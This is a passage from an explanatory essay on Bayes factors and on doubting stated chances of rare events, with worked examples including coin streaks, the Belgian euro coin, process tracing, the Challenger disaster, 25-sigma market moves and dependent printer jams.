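People who doubt a stated chance rarely know the true chance. To calculate a Bayes factor, they have to choose a spread, which is the weight they give each possible chance.

One simple choice is to give equal weight to every chance from 0 to 1. The probability of a single occurrence is then 1/2. After one occurrence, higher chances are more plausible than before, and the probability of another rises to 2/3. It rises to 3/4 after two occurrences and to 4/5 after three. Multiplying these four probabilities gives 1/5 for four in a row, and in general the probability of n in a row is 1/(n + 1).

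The Bayes factor is therefore 5,000 for the failed part, since 1/2 is 5,000 times 1/10,000. It is 2,000 for the four jams and about 1,092 for the 14 heads. The order is reversed if the alternative is instead that each event is twice as probable as stated, which gives factors of 2 for the part, 16 for the jams and 16,384 for the heads.

Another option is to spread the weight evenly across orders of magnitude. For chances from one in a million to certainty, each factor of ten gets a sixth of the weight, so a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 is as plausible as one between 1 in 10 and certainty. The Bayes factors are then about 724 for the part, 181 for the jams and 85 for the heads. All three are much lower than before, but their ranking is the same.

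| Alternative | One 1-in-10,000 event | Four 1-in-10 events in a row | 14 heads in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the stated chance (60% coin) | 1.2 | 2.1 | 13 |
| 1.5 times the stated chance (75% coin) | 1.5 | 5.1 | 292 |
| Twice the stated chance (two-headed coin) | 2 | 16 | 16,384 |
| 3 times the stated chance | 3 | 81 | impossible |
| 10 times the stated chance | 10 | 10,000 | impossible |
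| A chance of 1/2 | 5,000 | 625 | 1 |
| Certainty | 10,000 | 10,000 | 16,384 |
| All multiples from 1 to 10, weighted evenly | 5.5 | 2,222 | impossible |
| All chances from 0 to 1, weighted evenly | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,092 |
| Chances from one in a million to one, even in orders of magnitude | 724 | 181 | 85 |

The reversal occurs because both spreads give the part and the printer the same possible chances with the same weights, not because of averaging alone. At each of those chances, a single occurrence is at least as probable as four in a row, so its average probability is higher. The 14 heads have a slightly higher ceiling than the other two results, but they come last because a streak that long is improbable unless the chance of heads is close to 1. If we instead spread the weight evenly over multiples of the stated chance from 1 to 10, the four jams are again far stronger evidence than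 the failed part, by 2,222 to 5.5.

In a streak, later events contribute more to the Bayes factor than earlier ones. With the even spread, the first jam has a probability of 1/2 instead of the stated 1/10, so it contributes a factor of 5. The next three contribute factors of about 6.7, 7.5 and 8. The first of the 14 heads contributes nothing, because heads has a probability of 1/2 both for a fair coin and on average across the spread. The second contributes a factor of 4/3, and the fourteenth almost 1.9.

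A break in the streak can remove much of this evidence. If the printer prints a fifth job without jamming, the Bayes factor falls from 2,000 to about 370, because the chances of jamming near 1, which contributed most to the average, make a successful job very improbable. The ratio for a doubled chance falls only from 16 to about 14.

### Which spread is reasonable

An even spread from 0 to 1 is an extreme choice for the part, though it may look neutral. It puts 99.9% of its weight on failure chances above 1 in 1,000, more than ten times the stated figure, and half its weight on parts that fail more often than they work. Someone who thinks the rating might be somewhat optimistic would consider a very different alternative.

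The spread in orders of magnitude gives more weight to moderate errors. A third of its weight is on chances below the stated 1 in 10,000, where the part is more reliable than its rating. But 90% of the Bayes factor of 724 comes from failure chances above 1 in 10. If the highest believable chance is 1 in 10, the factor drops to about 87. A limit of 1 in 100 reduces it to about 11, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 to about 1.4. The lower limit matters much less, since extending the spread down to one in a trillion only halves the factor, to about 362.

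A single failure is therefore strong evidence against the rating mainly if the part might be failing very often, and the prior odds express how plausible that was beforehand. Further use would also help to show whether the part fails often. If it then works 100 times in a row, the Bayes factor falls from 5,000 to about 1 with the even spread, and from 724 to about 7 with the spread in orders of magnitude, because a part with a high failure chance would almost certainly have failed again.

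For a coin, the spread in orders of magnitude makes little sense, because most of its weight is on coins that hardly ever land heads. A single head would then favour a fair coin by about 7 to 1. An even spread is more reasonable, but it still makes a coin that lands heads 95% of the time as likely as one that lands heads 55% of the time.

Colling and Szűcs (2018), in *Statistical reform and the replication crisis*, show how much the choice of alternative matters with a coin that lands heads twice in ten tosses. The result favours a fair coin over one with a 70% chance of heads by about 30 to 1. If trick coins are usually heavily biased towards heads, it still favours fairness, by about 9 to 1. But it counts against fairness by about 2 to 1 if every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, and by about 1.5 to 1 if most biased coins are close to fair.

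That last spread puts about two-thirds of its weight on chances of heads between 39% and 61%. It gives a Bayes factor of about 16 for the 14 heads, compared with 1,092 for the even spread. An even spread limited to coins that favour heads gives about 2,185, because it puts no weight on coins that favour tails. Using the 2,185 figure is legitimate only if there was a reason before the tosses to suspect a bias towards heads.

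Colling and Szűcs regard it as an advantage of Bayes factors that they penalise vague alternatives. A hypothesis that allows a wide range of results has to divide its probability among them, leaving less for the result that occurred. The penalty can be enormous. The lecture notes *Bayesian Methods in Cosmology* (2017) compare a universe without dark energy with one that has some unknown amount of it. In the example, the measured density is 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.05, which puts it 14 standard deviations away from zero. If every density from 0 to 2 is equally plausible, the data favour dark energy by more than 10<sup>41</sup> to 1. If the range extends to 10<sup>120</sup>, the same data favour a universe with no dark energy by about 10<sup>78</sup> to 1. (The notes print 10<sup>88</sup>, an arithmetical slip.)

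The notes also give a reason to choose a narrower range. If the density were far above 100, structures such as galaxies could not have formed, and nobody would exist to measure it. With an upper limit of 1,000, the data again favour dark energy, by about 10<sup>39</sup> to 1. Knowledge of what is physically possible can therefore justify a spread, provided that knowledge doesn't come from the result under test.

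### Choosing the best-fitting alternative afterwards

Using whichever chance fits the result best avoids the choice of a spread, but it repeats the argument from improbability. For a single occurrence or an unbroken streak, the best-fitting chance is always 1, so the likelihood ratio is always at its maximum. Every event with a stated chance of 1 in 10,000 would then count as evidence of 10,000 to 1 against that chance whenever it happened.

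After one toss of a fair coin, for example, the best-fitting alternative is a two-headed or two-tailed coin, and the ratio against fairness is always 2. If someone chooses the alternative beforehand, a fair coin gives an average ratio of exactly 1, as Turing noticed. Choosing it afterwards raises the average to 2 for one toss and to about 20 for 250 tosses, although most sets of 250 give a much lower ratio.

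López and colleagues describe the same temptation in historical research. A researcher finds that nine of 12 pieces of evidence support a theory, and would like the theory to have predicted a share of exactly 9/12. A critic objects that the researcher chose this share after seeing the evidence. López and colleagues propose that the researcher commit in advance to averaging over every share above one half.

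The best-fitting alternative still sets an upper limit on the evidence against the stated chance. If it makes the result only a few times as probable as the stated chance does, averaging over several alternatives cannot produce strong evidence.

### A coin with 140 heads in 250 spins

In January 2002, shortly after euro coins came into circulation, newspapers reported that the Belgian one-euro coin was biased. According to The Irish Times' *Heads a better bet than tails when you toss the euro coin*, the Polish mathematicians Tomasz Gliszczynski and Waclaw Zawadowski and their students had spun one 250 times and got 140 heads. Gliszczynski said the mint struck the coin asymmetrically. The statistician Barry Blight told The Guardian that the result looked "very suspicious", because a fair coin would give a result at least as extreme less than 7% of the time.

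The physicist David MacKay asked whether the spins were evidence of bias. Hamaker's *A Probabilistic Analysis of the “Unfair” Euro Coin* works through his calculation. A fair coin lands heads exactly 140 times with probability about 0.0084. If every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, all 251 possible counts are equally probable, so 140 heads has a probability of 1/251, or about 0.0040. The Bayes factor against fairness is about 0.48, so the suspicious count favours a fair coin by about 2 to 1. *Bayesian Methods in Cosmology* notes that, under the same assumption, counts between 107 and 143 favour fairness.

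The formula for k occurrences in n trials shows why. If the coin's chance of heads is 60%, each head multiplies the ratio by 1.2 and each tail multiplies it by 0.8. The 140 heads and 110 tails give 1.2<sup>140</sup> × 0.8<sup>110</sup>, or about 2.7 in favour of the 60% coin. But the same result is about 290 million times more probable with a fair coin than with a 75% coin. The count is more probable than it would be with a fair coin only if the chance of heads is between 50% and about 62%, and an even spread puts just 12% of its weight in that range.

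A streak of fourteen heads gives a higher ratio the more strongly the alternative favours heads, so a strong bias always explains it better than a weak one. But with a mixed count such as 140 heads and 110 tails, a bias can easily be too strong to fit.

In his textbook *Think Bayes*, Allen Downey tries several other definitions of a biased coin. If a biased coin has either a 40% or a 60% chance of heads, with both equally plausible, the Bayes factor is 1.3 against fairness. With a triangular spread, which gives more weight to chances near 1/2, it is 0.84. With the best-fitting chance of 56%, it is 6.1, but Downey calls this definition "obviously bogus" because it would make any count other than exactly 125 heads evidence of bias.

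Hamaker also tries a family of bell-shaped spreads centred on 1/2. The spread most favourable to bias, in which the chance of heads typically differs from 1/2 by about five percentage points, gives a Bayes factor of only 1.94. Aust and colleagues quote a general formula that gives a similar limit. For a wide class of spreads, the Bayes factor for a p-value of p is at most 1/(−e × p × ln p), where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. This limit is about 2 for the euro coin's p-value of between 6% and 7%, about 2.5 for a p-value of 5%, and about 14 for a p-value of 0.5%.

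The evidence is weak by all of these calculations, though they don't settle its direction. Even the ratio of 6.1, which overstates the case for bias, is less than half the ratio of 13 that 14 heads give for a 60% coin chosen in advance.

With more spins, an equally unusual count would be weaker evidence against fairness, as Jeffreys's approximation implies. *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (2018) reproduces a table by Edwards, Lindman and Savage of four counts, each just unusual enough for a significance test to reject fairness at the 5% level. With an even spread, the Bayes factor in favour of fairness is 0.8 for 32 heads in 50 tosses, which slightly favours bias. The factor rises to 1.1 for 60 heads in 100, 2.2 for 220 in 400 and 11.7 for 5,098 in 10,000.

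This support for fairness depends on treating a chance of exactly 1/2 as a hypothesis in its own right. If every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is instead equally plausible before the spins, 140 heads in 250 make it about 97% probable that the Belgian coin favours heads, though probably only modestly. The two results are consistent because they answer different questions. The Bayes factor compares how well an exactly fair coin and a coin of unknown bias predict the count, while the 97% is the probability that the coin's unknown chance of heads is above 1/2. Downey (2020), in *Bayesian hypothesis testing*, considers the full range of plausible chances more useful than a Bayes factor because it contains more information and can guide decisions.

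Public interest in the coins also produced evidence about which spread is reasonable. *Ist der Euro fair?* (Futschik, 2002) reports 1,900 spins and tosses by Patrick Winter, a 14-year-old Viennese student, using one-euro coins from four other countries. In 250 spins each, a French coin landed heads 63% of the time and an Italian one 41%. When Futschik counted only spins in which the coin hit nothing and stayed on the table, the Italian coin landed heads in 17 out of 100, and another Italian coin in 23 out of 100. Of two Austrian coins, one landed heads in 47% of 100 undisturbed spins and the other in 39.5% of 200.

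Large biases are therefore realistic for spun coins, and an even spread is a less eccentric choice than it seems. It also doesn't always favour fairness. The French coin's 158 heads in 250 spins give a Bayes factor of about 500 against fairness, and the Italian coin's 17 heads in 100 give almost 2 billion.

Tossing gave different results. When Winter launched the coins with a catapult, an Austrian coin landed heads in 49% of 400 tosses, an Italian one in 47% of 150 and a French one in 53% of 150. None of these differs significantly from 1/2. A spread that suits a spun coin may therefore be much too wide for the same coin when tossed, and the coin in the 14-heads example was tossed. For 14 tosses, a Bayes factor near 16 is more realistic than 1,092 unless there is some chance of a two-headed coin or another trick.

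### One strong item and several ordinary ones

The same arithmetic applies when the pieces of evidence are not repeats of one event. López and colleagues apply it to process tracing, a method in political science that tests explanations of a particular case against documents, interviews and other evidence. In their invented example, a researcher wants to know why an authoritarian leader came to power. One theory is that the country's elites helped the leader to keep the left out of government, and the rival theory is that weak institutions failed to stop the leader's rise.

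The researcher has 12 pieces of evidence. Eight ordinary items are each five times as probable if the elites were responsible, and three are five times as probable if weak institutions were. The twelfth is a secret memo about a plan to open the way for the autocrat. The researcher considers this "smoking gun" 50 times as probable under the elite theory. If the items are independent under both theories, the combined likelihood ratio is:

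5<sup>8</sup> × 50 × (1/5)<sup>3</sup> = 156,250

The memo is the most striking item, but it contributes only a factor of 50. The eight ordinary items contribute a factor of 390,625, or 3,125 after three of them cancel the opposing evidence. Political scientists who use this method often add up evidence in decibels, which are identical to Turing's decibans. On that scale the eight ordinary items contribute about 56 decibels, the memo 17 and the opposing items −21, for a total of 52. Some researchers would give a smoking gun 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, but ten items with ratios of 2 have a slightly larger combined ratio of 1,024.

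A long list of ordinary items is vulnerable to small errors in judging each one because the errors compound, just as a small change in q changes (q/p)<sup>n</sup> a great deal. López and colleagues imagine a peer who agrees about which theory each item supports but thinks the ordinary items have ratios of only 1.5 and the memo a ratio of 2. The combined ratio is then about 15. Reducing the memo's ratio from 50 to 2 divides the total by 25, while reducing the ordinary ratios from 5 to 1.5 divides it by about 411.

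López and colleagues therefore suggest an additional calculation that uses only the number of items on each side. The elite theory implies that more than half of all the evidence the researcher could have found would support it, and the rival theory implies that at most half would. If all the shares each theory allows are weighted equally, nine supporting items out of 12 favour the elite theory by about 21 to 1. If the rival theory is instead given a share of exactly one half, the allowed value that fits the evidence best, the factor is only about 2.7. A researcher who thinks the memo should count as ten ordinary items can use 18 out of 21 instead, which raises the two factors to about 2,337 and 143.

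## Prior odds and mistakes behind a stated chance

Strong evidence against one stated chance can leave it more believable than weaker evidence leaves another, if the prior odds differ enough.

Suppose an ordinary-looking coin has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having two heads, and it then lands heads 14 times in a row. The likelihood ratio is 16,384 and the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, so the posterior odds that the coin has two heads are about 1.6 to 1, a probability of about 62%.

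Suppose engineers calculate that a part fails once in 10,000 uses, and it fails on its first use. About one such calculation in 100 contains a serious mistake, and when it does, the part has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. A mistake therefore makes the failure 1,000 times as likely. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 1,000 gives posterior odds of about 10 to 1, so the probability of a mistake is about 91%.

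The streak is 16 times as strong as the failure as evidence against the stated chance, but the stated chance is still less doubtful after the streak, because mistaken calculations are 100 times as common here as two-headed coins. In bits, the log odds that the coin is two-headed start at −13.3 and rise by 14 to 0.7, while the log odds that the calculation is mistaken start at −6.6 and rise by 10 to 3.4. The coin would need 17 heads in a row to become as suspect as the calculation.

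Ordinary evidence often overcomes prior odds much longer than 1 in 10,000. In an online essay on Bayes' rule, Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. At most one person in a million is called Mark Xu, but a listener would probably bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's license shows that name. His statement must therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 20 million, or 24 bits. The ratio is so high because people with other names hardly ever claim to be Mark Xu.

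A commenter on the essay points out that becoming nearly certain is harder. If one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfect forgery, seeing a driver's license can't make anyone more than 99.9% sure of a stranger's name. Certainty about the coin is limited in a similar way. Suppose that, before the tosses, a tosser who could make any coin land heads at will was as probable as a two-headed coin. Including this possibility raises the probability that something is wrong after 14 heads to about 77%, but lowers the probability that the coin has two heads to 38%. More heads could not distinguish the trick coin from the skilled tosser, but looking at both sides of the coin would.

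### When a streak starts to look suspicious

The length at which a streak starts to look suspicious gives a rough measure of the prior odds. *Bayesian models of inductive learning*, a tutorial for cognitive scientists by Griffiths, Tenenbaum and Kemp, uses prior odds of 999 to 1 in favour of a fair coin over a two-headed one. Five heads in a row reduce these odds to about 30 to 1, and ten make them about even.

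Five heads in a row look like a coincidence to most people, but ten begin to look suspicious. If people become suspicious when the odds of a trick coin reach about even, and this takes between 10 and 20 heads, they must start with odds between 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 1,000,000. The sequence HHTHT arouses no suspicion, although it is as improbable as five heads. Griffiths and colleagues say this is because it is hard to imagine how a coin that always produced HHTHT could work.

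This estimate assumes that people suspect a coin that always lands heads. If they instead suspect an unknown bias and consider every probability of heads equally plausible, 14 heads in a row have a Bayes factor of 1,092 instead of 16,384. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 999 for a biased coin would then need about 14 heads, rather than ten, to reach even odds.

Some priors prevent suspicion from developing. Griffiths and colleagues describe someone as confident that a coin is fair as if they had already seen 1,000 heads and 1,000 tails. After 25 heads in a row, this person puts the chance of another at 1,025/2,025, or 50.6%, barely more than the original 50%. The remedy is to reserve a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 for a coin that could have any bias. After the same 25 heads, the odds are then about 1,000 to 1 that the coin is of this kind, and the chance of another head rises to about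 96%.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Many stated chances of rare events come from a calculation, because the events are too rare to count. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculation of this kind gives the chance of the event only if its reasoning is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

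A safety report gives P(X given A), the probability of event X if the report's argument A is sound. The report can allow for mistakes in particular steps, but it can't fully allow for the possibility that the whole argument is mistaken.

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of the catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these two figures gives one in a million, so the overall chance is just over that, about 1,000 times the report's figure.

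If the catastrophe happened, the argument was almost certainly flawed. The prior odds of a flaw were 1 to 999, and the catastrophe is a million times as probable if the argument is flawed as if it is sound. The posterior odds of a flaw are therefore about 1,000 to 1, or a probability of about 99.9%.

These results depend heavily on the chance of the event if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues consider the hardest quantity to estimate. The table varies this chance and holds the other two figures from their example fixed.

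| Chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of the catastrophe | Probability of a flaw if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 0.1% |

The possibility of a flaw matters much less when the stated chance is moderate. Ord and colleagues suggest that it might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%. Similarly, a 1 in 10,000 chance that a coin has two heads hardly affects the chance that the next toss lands heads. But it raises the chance of 14 heads in a row from 1 in 16,384 to about 1 in 6,200, because a fair coin so rarely produces a streak that long.

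### Where mistakes come from

Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into errors of theory, model and calculation. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, astronomers take a general theory of gravity, use it to build a model of this asteroid's path, and then calculate what the model implies. If T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculation is correct, the probability that the argument is sound is:

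P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C)

Three components that are each 99% reliable therefore make an argument that is only 97% reliable.

All three errors have occurred in practice. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at between 20 and 40 million years, but nobody then knew about radioactivity, which also heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

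Estimates of how often such errors occur are rough. Journals had retracted only about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one analysis suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. Ord and colleagues conclude that a 1 in 1,000 chance of error in each simple calculation is not unreasonable. Retractions and hospital doses are poor guides to how often physicists make mistakes, and many errors don't change a paper's conclusion. But the argument holds as long as serious flaws are much more common than the stated event, and it is hard to believe that fewer than one safety report in a billion contains a serious flaw.

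For example, physicists estimated a chance below 2 in a billion per year that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, would produce a particle that would destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake in each would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. When the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the case for its safety. Physicists had relied on the Earth's survival of natural particle collisions, but nobody would be here to notice if it had not survived. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom obtained a limit of less than one in a trillion per year, so the danger was no greater than the physicists had estimated, despite the flaw in their argument.

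### Objections to raising the estimate

This outcome illustrates the objection that a mistake could make a stated chance too high as easily as too low. Ord and colleagues reply that if a stated chance is close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

Alexander (2010) explains this more fully in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. Suppose we know nothing about an election except that a model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Without the model, we would put the incumbent's chance at 50%. If the model has a bug, we no longer have a good reason to move so far from 50%, so the possibility of a bug should pull our estimate back towards it.

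Alexander also describes a case that needs no correction. Bob has a one in a billion chance of winning a lottery with a billion players. Someone may have rigged the lottery, but there is no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else. His chance is therefore still one in a billion even if the draw is unfair, as in the last row of the table above, and his winning is no evidence that it was unfair. The reply by Ord and colleagues works when a calculation has pushed a chance far below what people would otherwise have believed, but not when the chance is low because there are many similar possibilities.

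Ord and colleagues accept another objection, that no argument can completely remove the possibility of error, but answer that independent arguments reduce it. If two arguments for the same conclusion each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A safety study of the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments about the tiny black holes the collider might create. According to the study, they should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics makes unlikely. If they lasted and lost their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. However, arguments that depend on the same theory can fail together, and Ord and colleagues still thought the risk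 needed more analysis.

Critics also object that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

They also apply their argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion can be taken at face value. The remaining 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million still raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million, 100 times the report's figure.

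### The Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew. Shuttles had flown safely 24 times before. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at about 1 in 100,000, while its working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Feynman noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

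The 24 safe flights were very weak evidence for the managers' figure. The probability of 24 safe flights is 99.98% if the chance of a loss is 1 in 100,000, as the managers said, and 78.6% if it is 1 in 100, as the engineers said. The flights favoured the managers' figure by only about 1.27 to 1, or a third of a bit. The loss of Challenger was 1,000 times as probable on the engineers' figure, so the 25 flights together favour that figure by about 786 to 1.

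Uneventful trials are weak evidence because a low risk and a very low risk both make them likely. It would have taken about 688 safe flights in a row to support the managers' figure as strongly as one loss supported the engineers'. Telling 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10,000 would take even more, with over 25,000 safe flights needed to favour the lower figure by 10 to 1. Feynman noted that a very low risk could never be measured precisely because it would produce only perfect flights. He also compared the safe flights to surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, surviving favours an empty gun over a loaded one by only 1.2 to 1.

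The launch record of solid-fuel rockets was already better evidence than the safe flights. Of nearly 2,900 earlier launches, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably beyond the technology of the time. Each shuttle used two of these rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that the record came from unmanned rockets and that the chance of success for a manned vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

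On some of the safe flights, hot gas had also eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the solid rockets. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. Erosion is more probable if the joints are unreliable, so a flight that returned safely with damaged rings could be evidence against the managers' figure.

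Later studies also found that the managers had been wrong, but their estimates of the risk differed. According to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a formal analysis after the accident put the risk at roughly 1 in 100. collectSPACE reports that a later NASA study put it at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, including Challenger's last. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, explains that the risk barely fell over those 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes.

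The flight record alone isn't enough to choose between these estimates. Compared with a constant risk of 1 in 100, the higher figures make the loss ten times as probable but the 24 safe flights about one-eleventh as probable, so the two effects nearly cancel. The case for the higher figures has to rest on engineering knowledge of what could have gone wrong.

### Market moves of 25 standard deviations

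In August 2007, a large hedge fund run by the bank Goldman Sachs had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said it had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies. Under the normal distribution, or bell curve, results many standard deviations from the average are extremely rare.

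Some commentators said that such losses should happen once in 100,000 years. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculate that this badly understates how rare they would be. Under the normal distribution, a loss of at least five standard deviations should occur on one trading day in about 14,000 years, and a loss of at least eight about once in 6 trillion years. For 25 standard deviations, the daily probability is about 3 × 10<sup>−138</sup> and the expected wait is about 10<sup>135</sup> years. They compare this to winning the British national lottery 21 or 22 times in a row. Two such days running would have a probability of about 9 × 10<sup>−276</sup> if the days were independent. (The paper prints a figure about 10,000 times too high, because it squares a percentage as though it were a probability.)

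When the stated chance is as small as 10<sup>−138</sup>, the prior odds hardly matter. Suppose someone had thought there was only a one in a trillion chance that the bank's model badly underestimated large losses, and that even if it did, a loss this size had only a one in a trillion chance on a given day. A single such loss would still leave odds of more than 10<sup>113</sup> to 1 that the model was wrong. The argument from improbability comes closest to working without a definite alternative in cases like this, because nobody can reasonably be so sure of a financial model that they find such an improbable loss more believable than a mistake in the model.

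The mistake could have been simple. If the model's standard deviation was ten times too small, the move was really 2.5 standard deviations, which a normal distribution produces about once in 161 trading days. Or market losses may have fat tails, meaning that extreme losses are much more common than under a normal distribution. Fat tails can multiply the probability of such a move by much more than 10<sup>100</sup>, although Dowd and colleagues dismiss them as an excuse because a factor of 10<sup>100</sup> would still leave the probability negligible.

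The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb discusses a similar case in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). After the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners called the loss a ten-standard-deviation event. The probability of a loss at least that large is about 1 in 10<sup>23</sup> under a normal distribution, but 1 in 203 under the fat-tailed alternative that Taleb uses. Someone who had been 99.9999% sure that the distribution was normal should therefore lower that probability to about 2 in 10<sup>15</sup>. Taleb compares this to measuring a table with an unreliable ruler, where the measurement is better evidence about the ruler than about the table. The bank's figure of 25 standard deviations likewise depends on its own estimate of the standard deviation, and the simplest explanation is that the estimate was wrong.

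### Learning from one dramatic event

In 2024, Alexander made what looks like the opposite argument in *Against learning from dramatic events*, which asks how much it should matter whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak. Suppose someone had thought it equally plausible that the chance of a pandemic from a leak was 33% or 10% per decade, for an average of about 21%. A leak is 3.3 times as probable on the higher figure, so learning that one had caused COVID-19 would raise the forecast for the next decade to about 28%. Learning that a leak had not caused it would lower the forecast to about 20%. A person who would ban dangerous virus research at 28% should probably ban it at 20% too.

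Alexander applies the same reasoning to the attacks of September 11, 2001. He thinks analysts could have used the record of smaller attacks to predict an enormous one about every 50 years, and governments could have prepared for it. When the attack came, the analysts would have had little reason to change their forecasts. He supports this by saying attacks continued at about the same rate afterwards, but this is weak evidence because governments also spent heavily on preventing them.

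He allows several exceptions. An event can expose a flaw in the model behind a forecast, and some events seem so unlikely beforehand that a single case should change people's minds a lot. He also says he would not change his views if someone who shared his politics committed a mass shooting, but would start to change them if it happened twice in a row.

His leak example shows why the exceptions are needed. The forecast can never exceed 33%, even after a leak in every decade for a century, because the person gave no weight to any higher rate. Someone who still thinks heads and tails almost equally likely after 25 heads in a row has the same problem. Starting with a 1% probability that the leak rate is 90% per decade would fix the forecast. That probability would rise to only about 4% after one leak, but to 12% after leaks in two successive decades and 75% after leaks in five.

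An event can also discredit a stated chance without changing a sensible forecast much. The table shows what three people should have concluded from the loss of Challenger, if the only possible risks were 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100.

| Odds in favour of the managers' figure before the first flight | Risk on the next flight, after 24 safe flights | Risk on the next flight, after the loss | Probability that the managers were right, after the loss |
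|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 in 227 | 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| 100 to 1 | 1 in 11,400 | 1 in 113 | 11% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1 in 56,000 | 1 in 227 | 56% |

The person who began with even odds should almost completely abandon the managers' figure, but their forecast of the risk only about doubles. Alexander's advice fits this person, who had already taken a risk of 1 in 100 seriously. The person who trusted the managers by 1,000 to 1 should multiply their forecast by about 250, even though the managers' figure remains slightly more probable than the engineers'. The warning by Ord and colleagues is most useful to this second person before the accident, when the record of 121 failed rockets was already a good reason to doubt such confidence.

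## Streaks whose events are not independent

A single failure tests only the stated chance of failure, but a streak also tests whether the failures are independent. Calculating the chance of four printer jams in a row as (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000, assumes both that the stated chance of 1 in 10 is right and that the jams are independent. If the jams are not independent, four in a row can be much more probable than 1 in 10,000 even when the stated chance is right.

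A calculation that holds with or without independence uses a new probability at each step:

P(four jams) = P(1st) × P(2nd given the 1st) × P(3rd given the first two) × P(4th given the first three)

If the jams are independent and the stated chance is right, each of the four factors is 1/10.

### A common cause

Suppose a printer jams on one job in 10, except on one day in 100, when the paper is damp and every job jams. Someone who prints four jobs on the same day then gets four jams with probability:

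0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0101

Suppose a printer is said to jam on 1 job in 10. It does so on dry days, but on the 1% of days that are damp, it jams on every job. The probability that four jobs in a row on the same day all jam is then about 0.0101, which is 101 times the 0.0001 that comes from multiplying the stated chances. Yet the stated chance is nearly right for a single job, because the overall chance of a jam is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 10.9%. If jams were independent and each had a 10.9% chance, four in a row would be only 1.4 times as probable as multiplying the stated chances implies. If the printer instead jams on 1 job in 11 on dry days, its overall chance of jamming is exactly the stated 1 in 10, but four jams in a row are still about 101 times as probable as multiplication implies.

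| Jams so far | Chance of the latest jam, given the earlier ones | Likelihood ratio so far | Probability that the paper is damp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 1.09 | 9% |
| 2 | 18% | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 55% | 11 | 91% |
| 4 | 92% | 101 | 99% |

Almost all the evidence of dependence comes from the jams after the first. The error from multiplying the jams' individual probabilities also grows as the streak gets longer. For eight jams, multiplying gives a probability of 1 in 100 million, but the damp days alone give a probability of 1 in 100.

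With a single event, the same arithmetic means that the stated probability itself is far too low. Suppose a part has a stated failure chance of 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that it has a hidden crack that makes it fail at once. Its overall chance of failing is then 1.01%, which is again 101 times the stated chance.

Dependence can also make streaks rarer. If someone cleans the rollers after every jam, a second jam may be less probable than the first.

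### Differences between devices

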